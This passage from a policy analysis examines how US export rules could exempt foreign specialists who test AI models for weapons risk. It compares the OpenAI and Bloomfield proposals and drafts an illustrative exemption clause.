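These corrections were slow for different reasons. Changing the intrusion-software entry required agreement among the Wassenaar states, while BIS wrote the standards rules itself but began with an exception for one company. The biological list also comes from an international group, so a license exception, which BIS can write alone, would probably be quicker than changing the list. Even an exception can take years, since ACE took effect more than four years after the Wassenaar states published their new text.

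Several generations of AI models could be released and replaced in that time. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) argues that any new control on AI should be narrow from the start. The Export Control Reform Act supports this approach for emerging technologies because it requires regulators to consider how a control would affect development in the United States, as well as foreign development and whether the control would limit the technology's spread abroad.

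## How narrowly an exemption for safety testing can be drafted

In late 2025, OpenAI and the lawyers Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel separately asked the government to let AI companies test models for weapons risk without getting a license for each foreign tester. OpenAI made its request in a few lines and attached almost no conditions. The lawyers listed conditions but did not draft a rule. The effect of either proposal would depend on its wording, because a loose exemption could cover ordinary product development and a tight one could exclude the specialists companies find hardest to replace.

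### What the proposals ask for

In a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked that BIS and DDTC "provide general authorizations" for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work, or confirm that companies need no authorization for them (Lehane, 2025). The request covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) work "and other sensitive domains".

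Announcing that the work needs no authorization would go further than issuing a general authorization, because the agency would have no authorization to attach conditions to. Lehane expected companies to use "vetted personnel" but did not say who would vet them or against what standard. He was more careful about child-safety testing. He wanted the Justice Department to give companies immunity for it, but he accepted strict containment and the use of testing protocols cleared by a Justice Department section or a similarly reputable body.

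OpenAI's request also leaves out the Energy Department. BIS and DDTC cannot waive that department's Part 810 rules or the secrecy rules on nuclear weapon design, so their authorizations would not cover much of the nuclear testing.

Bloomfield and colleagues start with guidance. They want BIS and DDTC to:

- confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve US national security interests;
- explain which licenses suit evaluations, including long-term ones;
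- set up faster reviews with guaranteed response times;
- state that evaluations need no license under the EAR's limits on US persons' support for weapons programs.

The agencies could probably do most of this without amending their regulations. But Bloomfield and colleagues also propose a new EAR license exception and a parallel ITAR exemption, under which "approved organizations" could test models and work on mitigations with foreign specialists. They suggest limiting the exemptions to people from specified low-risk jurisdictions and requiring security protocols, staff screening, records and periodic audits. They would treat chemical, radiological and nuclear testing the same way, because companies usually test for these risks together. They do not say who would approve an organization, which jurisdictions count as low-risk, or how many days a fast review should take.

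The two exemptions would have to match because a model's answer can fall under either regime. If BIS acted alone, a Canadian tester still could not safely read raw answers about military agents.

As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have issued an exemption or general authorization for safety testing, and Congress does not appear to have enacted one. The summary of BIS's November rule on remote access to chips does not mention safety testing. BIS is accepting comments on that rule for 60 days, but only on the changes the rule makes, so the comment period is a poor opportunity to request a testing exemption. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls rather than relax them.

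### Which organizations

The wordings in italics below are illustrations, not quotations from any proposal.

A broad exemption might cover *any person who tests an AI model for safety*. A two-person start-up would qualify on its first day, and so would a front company that a foreign intelligence service had set up to exploit the exemption.

A narrow exemption might cover only organizations it lists by name. The Commerce Department took this approach in its June 26 letter to Anthropic, which exempted "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A company can check a list quickly, but the list leaves out any evaluator that officials have not yet considered, and the word "employees" may exclude a freelance biologist whom a listed firm hires for a week.

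Accreditation could replace the list. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, a submission from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) propose accreditation as a way to protect AI developers from lawsuits over biological harm. They do not discuss export controls. Under their plan, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write biosecurity standards, and a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would accredit private evaluators to certify that companies met them.

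An export exemption could cover any evaluator with a specified accreditation, so that a new firm could qualify without waiting for officials to amend an annex. Hopkins and colleagues criticize a California bill because it would encourage developers to shop for the least demanding certifier. Export accreditation would have the same weakness if several bodies could grant it. Accreditation would also have to cover security, since a firm can be good at testing a model's answers about toxins but careless about securing its shared drives.

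### Which nationals

OpenAI's phrase "vetted personnel" does not restrict nationality. A narrower rule might cover only "nationals of Australia Group countries", and a still narrower one only "nationals exclusively of Australia Group countries". The last version would exclude a researcher with British and Iranian citizenship, even if she had lived in London since childhood.

An exemption for Australia Group nationals would help a laboratory with specialists from allied countries more under the ITAR than under the EAR. Under the EAR, it would add little in biology beyond ricin and saxitoxin, but under the ITAR even allied specialists now need DDTC's approval to read data on military biological agents. The ITAR exemption is probably also harder to get, since the State Department kept those agents out of its existing exemptions for allies.

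### Which fields

"Other sensitive domains" has no clear boundary. It presumably includes cyberattacks, but a company could argue that it also includes radar or missile guidance.

A narrow exemption could list control entries, such as technology under 1E001 and technical data under Category XIV(m). Reviewers can check a document against an entry, but a model's answers don't stay within a single entry. A question about a listed virus may lead to an answer about equipment that a different entry covers. If the exemption didn't list that entry, the tester would have received an unlicensed export that nobody could have predicted.

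A drafter could solve this with a separate rule for stray answers, under which the tester stops reading, the laboratory seals the file, and the agency gets a prompt report. Just Security argues that regulators cannot expect AI companies never to fail, and should be strict about the most sensitive technology and more flexible about broad dual-use categories. The rule fits that approach for most EAR technology. DDTC might refuse to apply it to data on military agents, because the tester would still know what she had read.

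A first exemption could leave out cyber testing, which already has License Exception ACE, and nuclear assistance, for which the Energy Department would have to write any exemption.

### Which tasks, and whether repairs count

An exemption for "AI safety work" would cover almost anything a safety team does, including routine training that makes a model more polite. An exemption for "questioning a model under a written test plan" would cover the test but not the engineers' work to fix the problems found. If one of those engineers is Canadian, the laboratory could discover a dangerous answer with her help and then need a license to show her the examples she must block.

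Bloomfield and colleagues would exempt mitigations as well as evaluations, which seems right. Exempting *any work that makes a model safer* would bring back the problem of routine training. A narrower exemption would cover *correcting a weakness that a covered test has found, and checking the correction*. This would let engineers see the failed transcripts and rerun the test, but it would stop a team from building a filter from controlled examples before anyone has tested the model. That is a modest drawback, because the team can usually start with failures from the company's previous model.

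### Records, audits, duration and withdrawal

| Choice | Broad wording | Narrow wording | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | *Keep appropriate records* | *Log everything each foreign tester reads, and keep the log for five years* | The broad rule lets a company delete transcripts; the narrow one creates an archive of dangerous answers |
| Audits | *Provide records on request* | *Have an accredited outsider audit the work every year* | The broad rule works only if officials know what to request; the narrow one may cost too much for small evaluators |
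| Duration | *Until revoked* | *For one model, for 90 days* | The broad rule may outlast the reasons for it; the narrow one blocks later retesting |
| Withdrawal | *After 30 days' notice* | *At any time, without notice* | The broad rule leaves a suspect tester in place for a month; the narrow one can stop a sound test overnight |

Usage logs would not show every leak. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, observes that the June order to Anthropic did not prevent an American from querying the model and forwarding the answers to a foreigner. The ordinary deemed-export rule would still apply if an answer contained controlled information, but the logs would show only the American's queries. An auditor would therefore also need to see how the team shares files.

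BIS has already made an export exemption conditional on reporting. Its November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts shipments to companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Chips are easier to count than what a tester learns, so a testing exemption would need reports both before and after access.

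A fixed expiration date would make the agencies review the exemption. Lehane recommends periodic review and "sunset clauses" for new federal AI regulations, so OpenAI could hardly object to an expiration date for this exemption.

The terms for withdrawing an evaluator's approval need the most careful drafting. BIS can already revoke any license exception without notice, and Cremean argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. An evaluator that lost its approval unfairly could not count on a judge to restore it, so any protection would have to be written into the exemption.

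### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's illustration, and no agency or organization has proposed it. BIS would adopt it for the EAR, and DDTC would adopt a parallel version for the ITAR.

> 1. An approved evaluator may release listed, unclassified information to a named foreign tester without a license if the tester needs it to (a) test, under a written plan, whether an AI model could help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, or (b) correct a weakness found by such a test and check the correction.
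> 2. The evaluator must screen the tester and send the agency the tester's name and the plan. A tester who is a national only of listed countries may start after five working days unless the agency objects. Any other tester may start when the agency approves. The agency must decide within 15 working days.
> 3. The tester may not pass the information on, and nobody may use it for another purpose or for laboratory work.
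> 4. The evaluator must log what each tester reads and keep the log for five years. If a model's answer contains unlisted information, the tester must stop reading. That release is not a violation if the evaluator followed the plan and reports it within two working days.
> 5. Approval lasts two years. The agency may suspend it immediately, with written reasons. Earlier releases remain lawful.
> 6. Good-faith testing or repair by anyone for the purposes in paragraph 1 is not support for a weapons program.
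> 7. Evaluators may publish findings that contain no listed information. This clause does not affect the exclusions for published information and fundamental research, or liability for a model's answers to the public.

Paragraph 6 would have to amend section 744.6 of the EAR, because no license exception applies to that section's weapons entries.

The exemption clause could not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter like the one Anthropic received in June. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule left the department's underlying legal authority intact. A new letter could require an individual license even for safety testing, unless the department expressly excluded approved evaluations.

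### An expert from outside the Australia Group

Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco wants a Brazilian virologist to judge a model's answers. Under the clause, the laboratory sends her name and the test plan to both agencies and waits up to 15 working days (about three weeks). An ordinary BIS license can take 39 days even if no department objects.

Three weeks is fast enough if the laboratory knows before the test that it will need her, but too slow if a strange answer appears in the second week of a three-week test. OpenAI's wording would let her start as soon as someone had vetted her. An exemption limited to Australia Group nationals would leave her subject to the ordinary license process. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' plan, whether she qualified would depend on whether the agencies counted Brazil as low-risk.

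### A Chinese national on a laboratory's staff

The clause would help a Chinese engineer much less. BIS could approve her for some dual-use technology within 15 working days, but DDTC would almost certainly refuse her under its policy of denial for China, so she still could not read raw biological answers.

OpenAI's wording could admit a foreign national if her employer had vetted her, and officials would probably resist that feature most. Just Security cites a report by The Information that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models altogether, until the industry objected. An exemption that agencies might realistically adopt would limit her to writing questions and analyzing scores, which she can already do.

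### An independent tester with no institution

A Canadian in San Francisco who finds ways around models' safeguards and has no employer cannot be an approved evaluator. An approved evaluator can still name her as a tester, because paragraph 1 does not limit testers to employees.

An exemption that requires a sponsor helps a tester only if someone is willing to sponsor her. A company may not want to sponsor a tester who has embarrassed it before, though such testers are often worth hearing from. Testers would depend less on the companies they criticize if CAISI or a university could also sponsor them.

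An independent American who tests a model alone needs no exemption to read its answers, but she may worry about the limits on supporting weapons programs. Paragraph 6 protects testing "by anyone." If it protected only approved evaluators, a prosecutor could argue that everyone else's testing was prohibited support.

### Publication of results

Paragraph 7 lets an evaluator publish a model's score on a set of questions about toxins. A broader wording, *evaluators may publish their results*, could let an evaluator release controlled answers in an appendix. A narrower one, *evaluators may publish only with the agency's approval*, would give officials a veto over findings that embarrass them or a favored company.

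A university group that intends to publish everything should probably not use the exemption. Its research is generally excluded from the EAR already, but only if it accepts no proprietary or national security restrictions, as Mayer Brown (2026) noted in March. Paragraph 3 is such a restriction, and a group that accepts it could lose the exclusion for any results the paragraph covers, despite paragraph 7. If the group does use the exemption, it should keep the files it receives that way separate from its open research.

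### Product work under a safety label

Suppose a company that sells a model to vaccine makers wants its foreign engineers to improve the model's answers about growing viruses, and calls the project a "biosafety evaluation". OpenAI's phrase "related to AI safety work" might cover this project, but the clause does not, because the engineers are neither testing for weapons risk nor correcting a weakness found by such a test.

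A more careful company could run a real weapons test and then use the best answers to train its commercial model. Paragraph 3 forbids this, but an inspector would need evidence of what happened to the files. The list of people with access might help, since the company would find it hard to justify a test plan that names 3 biologists and 40 product engineers.

Some overlap between testing a model's safety and measuring its abilities is unavoidable. A company can learn from a biology test score both that its model is dangerous and that the model is good at biology. The company should be free to learn both, as long as the test required each release of controlled information.

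### Objections to an exemption

*A foreign intelligence service could place someone on a test team.* Vetting people more deeply as their access increases reduces this risk. Just Security recommends it and notes that the Security Level 5 Task Force's proposed standard for AI security does too. But a company cannot search intelligence files, while BIS can check an applicant through government channels before it issues a license. An exemption that relied only on the employer's vetting would lose that government check. Paragraph 2 keeps a short version of it by giving BIS each name five working days in advance. That is enough time to search existing records but not to investigate someone properly, so a well-prepared agent with a clean history and a Canadian passport could still get through.

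*Companies could misuse the safety label.* Strict liability partly addresses this, because a company that relies on an exemption without meeting its conditions has made an unlicensed export. That should deter a large company with lawyers and government contracts. It would deter a small firm less, especially if the firm thought nobody would read its logs.

Just Security argues that a missile schematic would carry the same risk in a chat window as in a leaked file, and that a model, unlike a file, can also troubleshoot a design and adapt its explanations. This risk is the best reason to keep an exemption for safety testing narrow, particularly for unreleased models without safeguards, whose answers may not be available anywhere else.

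The objection is weaker when the public can already get the same answer. Just Security says regulators should consider whether foreign models have comparable abilities. If a freely downloadable Chinese model explains the same step, hiding the American model's answer from a British toxicologist protects very little. Testing also leaves better evidence than public use. Just Security notes that an adversary who prompts a public model leaves few traces that others can find independently, whereas an approved evaluator would have a log of what each tester read.

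*An exemption could give companies less reason to test carefully.* As Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, companies have a reason to test because they may be liable for a public model's answers. A rule that exempted all AI-related exports would remove that reason, so paragraph 7 relaxes the rules only for the test and leaves the company's liability for public answers unchanged. The agencies could add pressure by requiring evaluators to report serious findings, although some companies might then avoid using the exemption or avoid looking for serious problems.

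### Whether existing licenses are enough

Much of the case against a new exemption also comes from Bloomfield and colleagues, who acknowledge that BIS and DDTC already issue multiyear licenses. A company with a stable team could apply for one now. The government would examine each person and could set conditions to suit the work.

There is also little public evidence that licensing harms safety testing. OpenAI told the White House that licensing is lengthy, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite its letter as a sign that the problem is real. But neither says how many tests licensing delayed, how many applications the agencies refused, or how many specialists companies turned away. Companies have an interest in fewer rules, and some of the delay may come from companies applying late.

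Multiyear licenses still leave three gaps. They do not help when testing unexpectedly requires a new specialist. They cover only the information described in the application, and a new model may produce information outside that description. A small evaluation firm may also lack the staff to file separate applications with two agencies for every tester.

Better guidance would narrow all three gaps. BIS and DDTC could publish a template description for testing licenses that covers whatever a model may produce on named subjects, and promise a decision within 15 working days. If they did both, most permanent test teams would have little need for an exemption. The remaining need would come from specialists hired at short notice and allied experts who need to read ITAR data.

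The agencies should therefore issue guidance first, but they should start drafting an exemption before they know how well the guidance works, because drafting could take years, as it did for ACE. Meanwhile, BIS and DDTC could publish how many testing-related applications they receive and how long each decision takes. Neither the companies nor their critics have these figures now.
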